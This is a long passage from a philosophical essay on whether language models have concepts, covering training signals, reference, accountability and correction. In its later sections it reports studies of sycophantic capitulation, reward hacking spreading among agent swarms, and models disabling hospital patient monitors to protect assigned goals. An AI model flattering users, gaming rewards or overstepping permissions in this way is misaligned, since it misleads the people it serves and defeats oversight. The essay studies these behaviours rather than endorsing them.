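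Butlin thinks the chatbot could even have *our* concepts. Suppose it calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo, and the patient tells it that a tattoo is something else. If it then changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to people who know better, as Burge's patient defers to doctors about arthritis. Butlin concludes that the chatbot's concept can take its content from the public word in the same way. An odd gap in understanding needn't stop a thinker from sharing a concept, since people who have been blind from birth can understand the word "red". So a chatbot that had read every textbook on headaches might share our concept of a headache without ever having had one.

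Goldstein and Levinstein object that if a model's training task limited what it could represent, the same reasoning would limit human thought. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet nobody concludes that people can think only about survival and reproduction. A model trained to predict text might likewise represent the world in order to predict text. Butlin can accept this point, since the nurse in his example represents skin in order to give advice. But he has to claim that a model predicts text well enough by tracking what people write, without tracking what they write about.

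### Sydney and Canberra

What people write and what is true come apart when most writers are wrong. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's training data contains many texts with the words "The capital of Australia is", and that 60 per cent of them continue with "Sydney" and 40 per cent with "Canberra". In pretraining, a model's loss on each text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "Sydney" the probability s and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

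L(s) = −0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 99% | 2.77 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. Of these three models, the one that gives the truth a probability close to 1 predicts the texts worst.

The best predictor isn't exactly mistaken about Australia, either. A researcher studying popular errors could report the same 60 and 40 per cent and be right. If the model always writes the most likely word, it will write "Sydney" and mislead a traveller, but pretraining won't discourage the state that produced the word. For this one sentence, Butlin's explanation is better.

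But other texts about Australia mention where parliament met, where ambassadors live and how long ministers spend driving to the coast. The writers may never state what the capital is, but what they write depends on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are vastly more ways to describe the world than states of the world to describe, so a network with limited capacity can predict more by tracking the facts that many sentences depend on than by memorising the sentences one by one. They suggest this tentatively, and only for some subjects.

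Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board helps it predict legal moves. They say the record has the function of tracking the board. It does seem to have a function, but it's a weak example of a state that is about something beyond text, because the list of moves already determines where every disc is. They themselves remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't.

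Geography is a better example. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Gurnee and Tegmark, in 2024, used probes to read the locations of places from the activity of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The locations formed a recognisable map, which no single sentence in the training texts could have supplied. A probe establishes only that the information is there, and it would take more work to find out whether training preserved it because it helped with prediction. Even if it did, the map might show where writers *think* places are. Most people are surprised to learn that Reno, in Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles. Places like Reno would be useful for testing whether a model's map matches the facts or common belief.

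### What the raters know

Training on ratings changes these probabilities. In a simple version of the usual method, training ideally multiplies the model's original odds for an answer by the odds that a rater prefers it. Before this training, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 40 to 60. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the raters look up the answer and 95 per cent prefer "Canberra". The new odds are 40 × 95 to 60 × 5, so the model now gives "Canberra" a probability of about 93 per cent.

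But suppose the raters don't look it up and make the same mistake as the writers, so that 60 per cent prefer "Sydney". The odds of "Sydney" become 60 × 60 to 40 × 40, so the ratings raise the model's probability for this wrong answer from 60 to about 69 per cent.

In both cases, training strengthens states that lead to answers the raters like. The best explanation of why the careful raters liked "Canberra" is that Canberra is the capital, so it makes sense to say that training selected for truth. With the careless raters, it selected for agreement with a popular belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where training has stressed factual accuracy. The example suggests limiting it further, to subjects where the raters can find out what is accurate.

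The toad's problem also arises here. If the raters are always right about some subject, the true answers are the same as the ones raters accept, and the history of training won't by itself determine which of them a state has the function of producing. In a post on The Brains Blog about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, may track something close to the bridge but not exactly what people think about when they think of it.

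### Correction by a program

Automatic feedback needs no raters. For example, unit tests run a model's program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Training then strengthens whatever led to programs that passed.

Suppose that most of the programs in a model's training texts treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. They are wrong about 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A model trained only to predict those texts does well to copy the mistake, but a unit test for 1900 penalises the mistake however many programmers have made it. Like Crusoe's missing hens, the failed test shows that something was wrong but not what.

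But if the tests cover only the years from 1901 to 2099, the short rule and the full rule give the same answer every time. A model trained on these tests may later write a program that treats 2100 as a leap year. The model has got the calendar wrong, but it is much less clear that any of its states has failed to do what training selected it for. Millikan's reply about the hoverfly doesn't help here, because the short rule isn't bent and explains the model's success at least as well as the full rule does. If anything, a preference for simple rules favours the short rule, which is wrong about 2100.

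Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, can close this gap. A proof can cover every year at once, so the short rule would fail if the model had to prove that its program always agrees with the calendar's definition of a leap year. Lean would also reject a faulty step even if every living mathematician had accepted it. Anyone who holds that agreement makes an answer correct would have trouble explaining what the model got wrong in that case. But Lean can't check whether the definition someone typed in is the one people use for the calendar.

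### Whose standard it is

People wrote Lean, chose the unit tests and decided that passing them should count as success. So it may seem that the standard is theirs and the model only meets it or fails to. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, compares language models with the controllers that engineers tune to keep a machine at a set temperature or speed. In both cases, he says, a human judges the success. Kripke had similarly argued that whether a machine has broken down depends on what it is for.

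*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) develops this observation into a theory on which an AI system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to last, so on this theory the minerals had the function of forming plates. Similarly, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of tracking capital cities because people use the chatbot to answer factual questions, regardless of what its training rewarded.

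This is useful in practice because researchers who look inside a model usually want to know why it fails at what people now use it for, and its training history may matter little to them. The view contradicts Butlin, who thought that later uses don't fix what a state represents. It also means that the standard comes entirely from the user and isn't the model's own. Suppose the traveller and the researcher who studies popular errors run identical copies of the predictor, and both copies write "Sydney". On this view, the traveller's copy has misrepresented Australia, while the researcher's has correctly reported what people tend to write.

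Functions that come from training don't vary in this way. The developers chose the test for 1900, but once training has strengthened a state because it helped programs pass that test, the state has that history no matter who uses the model next. Similarly, shepherds bred collies to gather sheep, and a collie's ability to recognise sheep has a function even though people chose what to breed for. If a collie sets off after a white boulder, it has made a mistake, even if its owner wanted the boulder fetched. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point about meaning. A model's states depend on people for *how* they came to be about uranium, but it doesn't follow that they are about it only because someone interprets them that way.

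This answers the objection only in part. A collie also has needs that no shepherd gave it, and if it misjudges a cliff, it falls. If Crusoe makes a mistake, she loses her hens. A model that fails a unit test loses nothing that we know of, and its weights change only because someone has arranged for them to. On a function-based account, a state needs only a history of selection to be able to misrepresent. But if having a standard of one's own means having something at stake in meeting it, training against a checker doesn't provide that.

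## Whether a language model takes part in a community of correction

A thinker can make a standard its own without suffering for its mistakes, so a model isn't ruled out just because it loses nothing by failing a unit test. A child who calls a fox a dog rarely suffers for it. Her father tells her what it is, she accepts that she was wrong, and from then on she holds herself and her friends to the same standard. Language models get their words from people, which bears on the origin condition, and people judge what they write, which bears on the assessment condition. A model will also usually apologise when somebody objects, which bears on the accountability condition, but the apology is much weaker evidence than the other two facts.

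### Words with a history

A model's training texts contain the word "dog" because people who had met dogs, or had heard about them from others, wrote about them. Steffen Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that a history like this can be enough for the model's word to refer to dogs. He starts from Kripke's causal theory of names. On this theory, someone names a thing, others pick up the name, and a later speaker refers to the thing because a chain of uses links him to the naming. The speaker may know nothing true about the thing, but he must intend to use the name for whatever the people he learnt it from used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and names her aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention when she uses the name for her aardvark.

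Koch accepts that models, as far as we know, have no intentions, but replies that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People need it because they are free to start using a name differently. A model does not have this freedom, because its developers built it to go on using words as its training texts use them.

Mitchell Green objects that models don't use words in the same way as people. They work with statistics about words, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch answers that he is describing what developers built models to do, not how models do it, and that the causal theory was meant to let people refer to things they couldn't recognise. Green prefers a simpler test, on which producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar is enough. If he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that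 it is a noun and a verb, his "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Koch thinks an intention is also required, since an English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". But grammar had no part in producing the cough, so it fails Green's test as well, and the example doesn't show that anything more is needed.

### Whether deference takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that nothing can replace the intention. They discuss a case from Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold a view close to Koch's. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Although Gödel proved it and Lucy has no other beliefs about Peano, she has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that she refers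 to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him, and that a model can do the same.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about Lucy, but they say she defers to the website's author, and that deferring takes an intention. The intention can be implicit, so she needn't be able to put it into words. They explain an implicit intention as a link between a speaker's concepts and what she says. For example, Sita has one concept for the bats that fly and another for cricket bats. She sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about a cricket bat and is right. But her remark came from her concept of the animal, so she was talking about an animal and was wrong.

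They argue that models have nothing like Sita's two concepts. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, and a token may be a word fragment that means nothing by itself. They add that the letters of "bat" become the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket.

That last claim is true only of the list that enters the first layer, before the surrounding words have changed it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, contrast current models with older ones that gave each word one fixed list. A current model can therefore represent the two kinds of bat differently. If someone asks which mammals can fly, and a feature for the animal leads the model to write "a bat", that feature plays the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to Sita's concept. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in such an answer,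 but their own account of implicit intentions suggests looking for one in that feature.

They also have a more general argument. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and write the same things, so its outputs don't depend on what the words mean. Someone who thinks that reference depends on history can accept this case, although it is hard to imagine what these people could be writing about, since much of what we write about dogs depends on what dogs do. Burge made a similar point with his arthritis patient. If doctors had used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, a patient with the same body and habits would have had a different concept, and he would have been right to say that he had "arthritis"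 in his thigh. Nobody infers from this that the actual patient's word is meaningless.

Names that many people share are a harder problem for a purely causal theory. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if a famous boxer is the dominant source for "Muhammad", a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. Koch's version can avoid this result because the training texts use "Muhammad" for whichever Muhammad is under discussion, and a model built to follow that practice will do the same.

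Models therefore seem to meet the origin condition for most of the names and kind terms they use, but they still depend on people to keep those words tied to what they refer to. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the bearer of the name, from its consumers, who only use the name. Grindrod (2024) draws on this distinction to argue that models can't be producers. If everyone who knew Rex forgot him, a text-only model could go on writing "Rex" but couldn't check that the dog at the gate was still Rex.

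### Being judged

People constantly judge what models write, both as users and as raters during training. Arai and Tsugawa think these judgements make some of a model's sentences correct and others incorrect. They count a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, a response by which members of a practice treat a performance as wrong.

The way raters' verdicts reach a model makes this less straightforward. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. Its training minimises the average of

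−ln σ(r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>))

where x is the prompt, y<sub>w</sub> is the answer that raters preferred, y<sub>l</sub> is the other answer and r is the score that the reward model gives. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns a difference between scores into a probability. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

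The chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give a 73 per cent chance that raters prefer the first answer, and so do scores of −7 and −8. The scores rank answers, but no particular score divides the right ones from the wrong ones. A rater who has to choose between two false answers will still prefer one, and training will make the model more likely to give it. A father who says "No, that's a fox" is telling his daughter that her answer is wrong, not ranking it against another. Automatic checking is more like the father's correction, since each attempt passes or fails.

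Arai and Tsugawa go further and propose that truth, for a model, is whatever its practice with people establishes. They point out that if every "Apples are red" in the training texts became "Apples are rainbow-colored", a model would probably come to believe it. But a child whose family told her the same thing would believe it too, and she would be wrong. The example shows that models depend on testimony, as people do for most subjects, but it doesn't rule out that something beyond the testimony could make a model's sentence false.

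Models clearly meet the assessment condition, but so does a pocket calculator. Being judged is enough for an output to be a mistake by somebody's standard, but not for the system that produced it to have a concept. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an arrangement in which models generate possible moves in the game of giving reasons and people decide whether the moves are good. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* quotes Peter Wolfendale's description of this arrangement in its title. A ball is also in the game, and players and referees judge where it lands, but nobody thinks it has the concept OFFSIDE. Unlike a ball, models write some of the judgements themselves, so it matters whether they can answer for what they write.

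### The argument that models answer for nothing

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) argues that language models can't take part in a community of correction and therefore don't understand language. The "space of reasons" is the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's name for the setting in which people justify what they say. Sambrotta (2026) sets out the argument and extends it in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*.

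1. As Brandom holds, understanding a claim means grasping its inferential relations to other claims.
2. These relations are norms, and behaving in line with a norm isn't the same as following it.
3. People learn to follow such norms through correction that treats them as having committed themselves and as answerable for what they said.
4. Training only fits a model to statistical patterns among words, even when it includes human feedback.
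5. So models behave in line with the norms without following them.

If asserting something means committing oneself to it, a model that writes "That's a dog" hasn't asserted anything. The article argues against treating the model as a spokesman asserting it on someone's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person behind the words. It also rejects a comparison with toddlers, who are partway to making assertions, because a toddler has an incomplete grasp of the right norms, while a model responds to a different kind of norm, about which words go together. It concludes that models simulate assertion, and that users play along as if a responsible speaker had written the words. Sambrotta calls these outputs "degenerate speech acts".

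Step 4 is the weakest. It describes pretraining well, but not training in which a unit test penalises a model for treating 1900 as a leap year. There, the model learns to write the correct rule even if most programmers get it wrong. We can still call what it learns a statistical pattern, since training raises an average score, but then a statistical pattern can also track what is correct.

Learning through reward doesn't distinguish models from children either. In *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, Janović and Babič (2026) recall Sellars's account of how a child learns to talk. Adults who know the rules reward some of her responses and not others, until she goes from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet" as they do. At first she conforms because they have trained her, without seeing the rules as rules. She becomes accountable later, when she can use the rules to criticise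 other people and herself. If Sellars is right, we have to judge whether a learner is accountable by what it can do after training, not by whether reinforcement shaped it.

### The argument that playing well is enough

Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) starts from the same theory of meaning but reaches a more favourable view of models. Brandom uses "sentience" for the kind of awareness animals have and "sapience" for the grasp of concepts. Simonelli argues that a system could have sapience without sentience. If having a concept is mastering the inferential role of an expression, then a system could in principle learn that role from text, because text is full of inferences. Marchettoni (2025) similarly argues that an AI system counts as a reasoner among others as long as it can offer reasons and ask for them, however complicated its internal network is.

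Both sides can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has mastered a role. A woman who has learnt chess entirely from books, and can say which moves are legal and which are good, knows how to play chess even if she has never played a game that counted. Simonelli's side can say that a model knows what follows from "That's a dog" in much the same way. Sambrotta's side can reply that the woman already answers to other people for many other things, and that we don't know what would be left of her understanding without that. The reply is fair, but it makes the dispute difficult to settle with any human example.

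Arai and Tsugawa respond to the charge that models display only regularities. Members of a community see themselves as following norms, while an outsider can describe the same conduct as a set of dispositions. Sarah is still correcting Anne even if a neuroscientist describes what she does without using the word "correct". So a statistical description of a model doesn't rule out that the model follows norms, but it doesn't establish this either. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models genuinely use concepts.

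Tanner Leighton takes a position between the two sides. He argues that language models have a good deal of norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, but no norm-responsibility, the capacity to own one's commitments and be accountable for them.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for the second in a case study. He treated Claude Sonnet's answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends as a set of commitments. He then pressed the model to use more morally loaded words, and told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. This was one answer from one model, and people are also bad at taking things back. Larger experiments give a better idea of how models respond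 when they are wrong and when someone merely tells them they are.

### Looking again

An accountable thinker should be able to reconsider an answer and usually improve it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, told it to review its answer and find problems, then asked it to answer again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

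The same kind of prompt helped when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems then rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. So it could sometimes correct a wrong answer, but it couldn't reliably identify which of its answers were wrong. The instruction to find problems may also have misled the models, because it suggests that there are some. A nervous student might do no better if her teacher kept telling her to look for the mistake in a correct proof.

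Training can reduce this weakness. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each of a set of difficult mathematics problems. Before the training, its accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60 to 64.4 per cent. The training rewarded improvement between the attempts, which favoured changing wrong answers and keeping right ones. The gain between attempts was small, but the model received no feedback during the test on whether its first answer was right.

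Gemini's improvement resembles what the orangutan Siti did with the rattan. It suggests that a model can detect some of its own errors, which is one of Colin Allen's requirements. Allen also requires that it learn to do better as a result. A model may do better for the rest of a conversation, but its weights stay the same unless somebody trains it again.

### Giving way

Changing a wrong answer when someone objects is a sign of accountability only if the thinker can also keep a right one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one experiment, they told each assistant that they didn't think its answer was right and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. If a model apologises almost regardless of whether it was wrong, its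 apology is no evidence that it has recognised a mistake.

Later models were more discriminating. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then argued for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong and for a wrong answer if it was right. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, moving to a right answer in about 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. These figures partly reflect how many first answers were wrong, so they don't show that the models were three times as responsive to good corrections as to bad ones.

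Rebuttals that cited a source led to the most changes from right to wrong. This counts less against the models than it might seem to, because a person who defers to a citation on a medical question is often being sensible. People also defer to others without any evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. Nobody concluded that the volunteers lacked the concept LONGER, since most of them could see the right answer and gave it when they were alone.

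Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause by analysing a collection of raters' preferences. They found that agreement with the user's own views was among the features that best predicted which answer a rater would prefer. Human judgement can therefore make a model less accountable. If raters like an assistant that agrees with them, training will teach the model to satisfy the person correcting it rather than to find out whether the correction is right. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related contrast, saying that chatbots adapt to what users write but without the reflection on norms that Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication requires. That seems a fair description of Claude 1.3 under questioning, but it fits less well with a model that has learnt to improve its second attempt.

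### Knowing what one meant

People who answer for their words can usually tell a slip from what they meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do something similar. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether the word was intended. The usual reply was that it was an accident.

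He then repeated the test, but first altered the model's internal activity at an earlier point in the conversation by adding a pattern that represents bread. Now the model more often said that it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. If the model had judged only by whether "bread" suited the conversation, the change should have made no difference, because the visible text was the same. So its answer seems to have depended partly on a record of what it had been about to say. This is evidence against the view that nothing in a model could serve as even an implicit intention, though it also shows that a researcher can easily give a model a false one.

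In another test, Lindsey added a pattern for some concept and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at the task, detected the pattern and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the most favourable settings. It almost never reported a thought when he had added nothing. A thinker who so rarely reported its own states correctly would be an unreliable source on its own reasons, but people also often give confident and mistaken explanations of their choices, and we still hold them to what they say.

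### Conventions and cheating among models

All the correction discussed so far comes from people or from the model itself. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied groups made up only of models. In a typical experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last few encounters and had no information about the group as a whole. Within about fifteen rounds, nearly the whole group was using one name. This happened with all four models they tested, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

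The groups established a convention, and an agent that broke it lost points and tended to conform. Agreement makes an answer right in this game, just as it makes driving on the left correct in Britain. No name on the list was the true one, so the whole group couldn't be wrong. The result therefore does little to show that models have the concept DOG. If a group of models agreed to call foxes dogs, they would have a convention about a word, and perhaps a different concept, but they wouldn't have discovered anything about foxes.

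The groups also favoured some names even when an agent on its own had no preference among them. Another reason that agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence is that the copies may share their training and its mistakes. A model that consults 23 such copies of itself is in much the same position as Wittgenstein's newspaper reader, who learns nothing from a second copy of the same paper.

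Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) gives evidence that models can learn to cheat from one another. "Reward hacking" means getting credit for a task by a trick instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

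When the agents saw the teammate's cheat rejected, they were not much less likely to copy it. This is the most awkward result for the view that models already belong to a community of correction, because members of such a community can learn from the correction of others. If Anne hears her sister call a fox a dog and their father correct her, Anne doesn't go on to call it a dog herself. Vaid's agents seem to have learnt from the cheat that such a trick was possible, but to have given little weight to its rejection. They also carried the habit over to new tasks, whereas a child who has taken a correction to heart applies the correction to new cases.

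The agents may still have had the concepts that their tasks involved. A card sharp has to know the rules of poker as well as the other players do in order to cheat them, and an agent that understands a task well enough to fake it may understand it very well. The experiments count against the assumption that an agent will treat a standard as binding if it has that standard available and sees others enforce it.

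### What memory would change

The child who accepts that she saw a fox will also reconsider whether the animal she saw in the same place yesterday was a dog. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't reconsider its earlier judgements in this way, because it doesn't remember them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on an internet forum, treats memory as part of asserting something. Somebody who makes a claim offers a view she reached by weighing evidence, and she will continue that process if her listener questions her later. After a conversation with a model ends, there may be nothing that remembers making the claim.

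Some chatbots already keep notes between conversations, which removes part of the obstacle. Suppose a model identifies an animal on a farmer's camera as a dog, and the next day the farmer says it was a fox. With notes, the model can withdraw its claim, look again at last week's photographs and warn the farmer about his hens. Besides storing the correction, the model has to use it where it is relevant, and question it if the animal in the photograph is wearing a collar, which suggests a dog.

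Memory would make it easier to say that a model stands by what it has said, but it would do less to settle whether the model has the concept DOG. Some people with severe amnesia can't remember anything they said an hour ago, but they can still take a correction during a conversation, and nobody supposes they have lost the concept.

Memory also raises the question of what people would be correcting. The same weights may be running a million conversations at once. The farmer's correction changes only his own copy's notes, whereas retraining changes every later conversation but may preserve no record of who objected or why. Parents don't face this problem, because the child who learns something at home is the same child who uses it at school.

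### What sanctions would change

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, argues that language users must be able to learn from their mistakes, and that we must be able to teach them by praising, blaming and even punishing them. Blaming a flatmate for eating the leftovers, for example, works partly because he minds being blamed. On Sambrotta's view, today's machines don't qualify as language users because they can't appreciate a punishment or a reward.

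Sanctions change what a person does and also matter to him, but the first effect can occur without the second. Training changes a model's behaviour very effectively, but nobody has shown that it matters to the model. For some purposes it has to matter, since there is no point in resenting something that can't care. It is less obvious that judging correctly depends on caring about sanctions. A mathematician who finds an error in her own proof withdraws the proof because it is wrong, and this is a correction whether or not the error upsets her.

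A milder sanction is to stop taking someone's word, as vervets do with a companion that keeps raising false alarms. People could do this to a model whether or not it suffers. If the model kept a record of the subjects on which users had stopped relying on it, and became more careful about them without simply agreeing with everyone, it would be responding to a loss of trust much as an accountable speaker does. Sambrotta could still say that the model didn't mind losing trust, but he would then be relying on a claim about feeling. His argument starts from Brandom's account of commitment, which doesn't obviously need such a claim.

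For now, sanctions for a language model's mistakes usually fall on someone else. After his grandmother died, a man asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him.

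## What is being said when a model is said to have a concept

The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada didn't need to ask whether the airline's chatbot had the concept REFUND. If it had asked, two experts could have given opposite answers while agreeing about everything the chatbot did, because people use the sentence "The model has the concept" to make at least four different claims. For the concept HARM, they are:

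1. Something inside the model tracks harm.
2. The model has the capacities that go with the concept, such as recognising harm and working out what follows from it.
3. The concept it has is the one people have, and not just a similar one.
4. The model is answerable for its judgements about harm.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

### Tracking harm and understanding it

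A feature for harm would support the claim about tracking. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for such features using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, one of which covers care and harm. It used short descriptions of moral situations and found that the kinds correspond to separate directions in a model's activity. Models learn to separate the kinds during pretraining.

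A model could keep harm apart from unfairness without representing how the two are related. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) investigates this through the angles between such directions. If u is the direction for harm and v the direction for unfairness, the angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If cos θ is close to 1, the directions for harm and unfairness nearly coincide, and the model represents that something is morally relevant without distinguishing the two. If cos θ is close to 0, the model represents them separately, with nothing that relates them. With a value in between, the model could represent them as different but related, which the researchers regard as a precondition for moral reasoning. But a model might meet this precondition and still fail to infer that a drug that damages the kidneys would be especially harmful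 to a patient with only one kidney.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) comes closer to testing capacities. The researchers had models compare harms and used the answers to place each harm on a scale. They also set up conflicts between a model's assigned goal and a harm, such as disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour without permission. In one version the model uses tools over several steps and the prompt states the harm, while in another the prompt gives only the facts and the model has to infer the harm.

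A model that held back only when the prompt mentioned harm would have a poor grasp of what follows from the facts. But suppose a model ranks the loss of the monitors as very harmful, infers from the facts that patients may die, and disables the monitors anyway. That would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks HARM, because people who harm others deliberately, such as poisoners, need the concept too.

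### A mistake or a different concept

Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark reports that describe harm. The model marks "The surgeon removed her appendix", but not "He lost his job because a colleague lied". It may have the concept HARM and have made two mistakes, or it may have a different concept, DAMAGE, which applies to any injury to the body, and have used it correctly both times. The same problem arose with the walker who took a fox for a dog.

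Millière and Buckner describe a test for whether an error comes from misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe of the model's activity classifies the subject as plural. If changing that activity to represent a singular subject corrects the verb, the model probably made the error because it had misrepresented the subject's number.

A researcher could do something similar with the hospital's model by turning down the feature for harm while the model processes the sentence about the appendix. If the model then leaves the sentence unmarked, she has found what caused the verdict, but not whether it was wrong. She has corrected a mistake if the feature represents harm, but if it represents damage, she has made the model miss damage that was there. Millière and Buckner accept this limit, saying that the test works only once a theory has supplied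 a standard of correctness.

A theory of Buckner's that they mention in a note is more helpful here. It holds that what a state represents depends on what it tends to indicate better through the thinker's own error correction. So the researcher should look at how the model responds as it learns more.

| What the researcher does | What to expect if the model has HARM | What to expect if it has DAMAGE |
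|---|---|---|
| Explains that the operation saved the patient's life | It withdraws its verdict and stops marking fillings and vaccinations too | It keeps its verdict, or makes an exception for this operation only |
| Asks what follows from its verdict | The patient is worse off, and somebody may owe her an apology | The patient has a wound that needs care |
| Explains what the lie did to the man | It marks the lie, and then other losses that leave no wound | It still doesn't mark the lie |

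She should also object to some verdicts that are plainly right, such as one about a beating. If the model withdraws those too, it is only yielding to objection, and she can learn little from its other withdrawals.

Retraining the model would be a less useful test, because it might replace the concept DAMAGE with HARM instead of correcting the model's mistakes about harm. How far each correction spreads gives some evidence of which has happened. If two or three examples about surgery change the model's verdicts on dentistry, vaccination and slander, it probably had the concept HARM already. If it needs thousands of examples of every kind, the developers have probably taught it a new concept.

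There may not always be an answer to whether a model has our concept. People disagree about whether an insult harms anyone, or whether a wife's deception harms her husband if he never finds out. We usually say that they disagree about harm, because they use a public word and accept one another's objections as relevant. A model that defers to other speakers about "harm", as Burge's patient defers to doctors about arthritis, has a similar claim to having our concept, even if it is often wrong.

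### Whether the dispute is verbal

We can test whether a dispute is verbal by restating it without the disputed words and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose Anne says that the hospital's model has the concept HARM, because it can recognise harm and say what follows from it. Sarah says that it doesn't, because nobody can hold it to its verdicts. If they stop using the phrase "has the concept", they may find that they agree about what the model can do and who is responsible for it. Millière and Buckner suspect that something similar happens in the debate about whether models reason. Some philosophers say that a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, while others would say that an animal reasons when it works out what to do from similarities to past cases.

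Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks much of the disagreement about models and language arises because philosophers apply different theories of meaning to the same facts. On Paul Grice's theory, a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to respond partly because they recognise her intention. Someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic, rather than to clear a theatre, means nothing by it, and neither does a model if it has no such intentions. On a theory that explains meaning by a sentence's role in inference, the model's output can still be meaningful.

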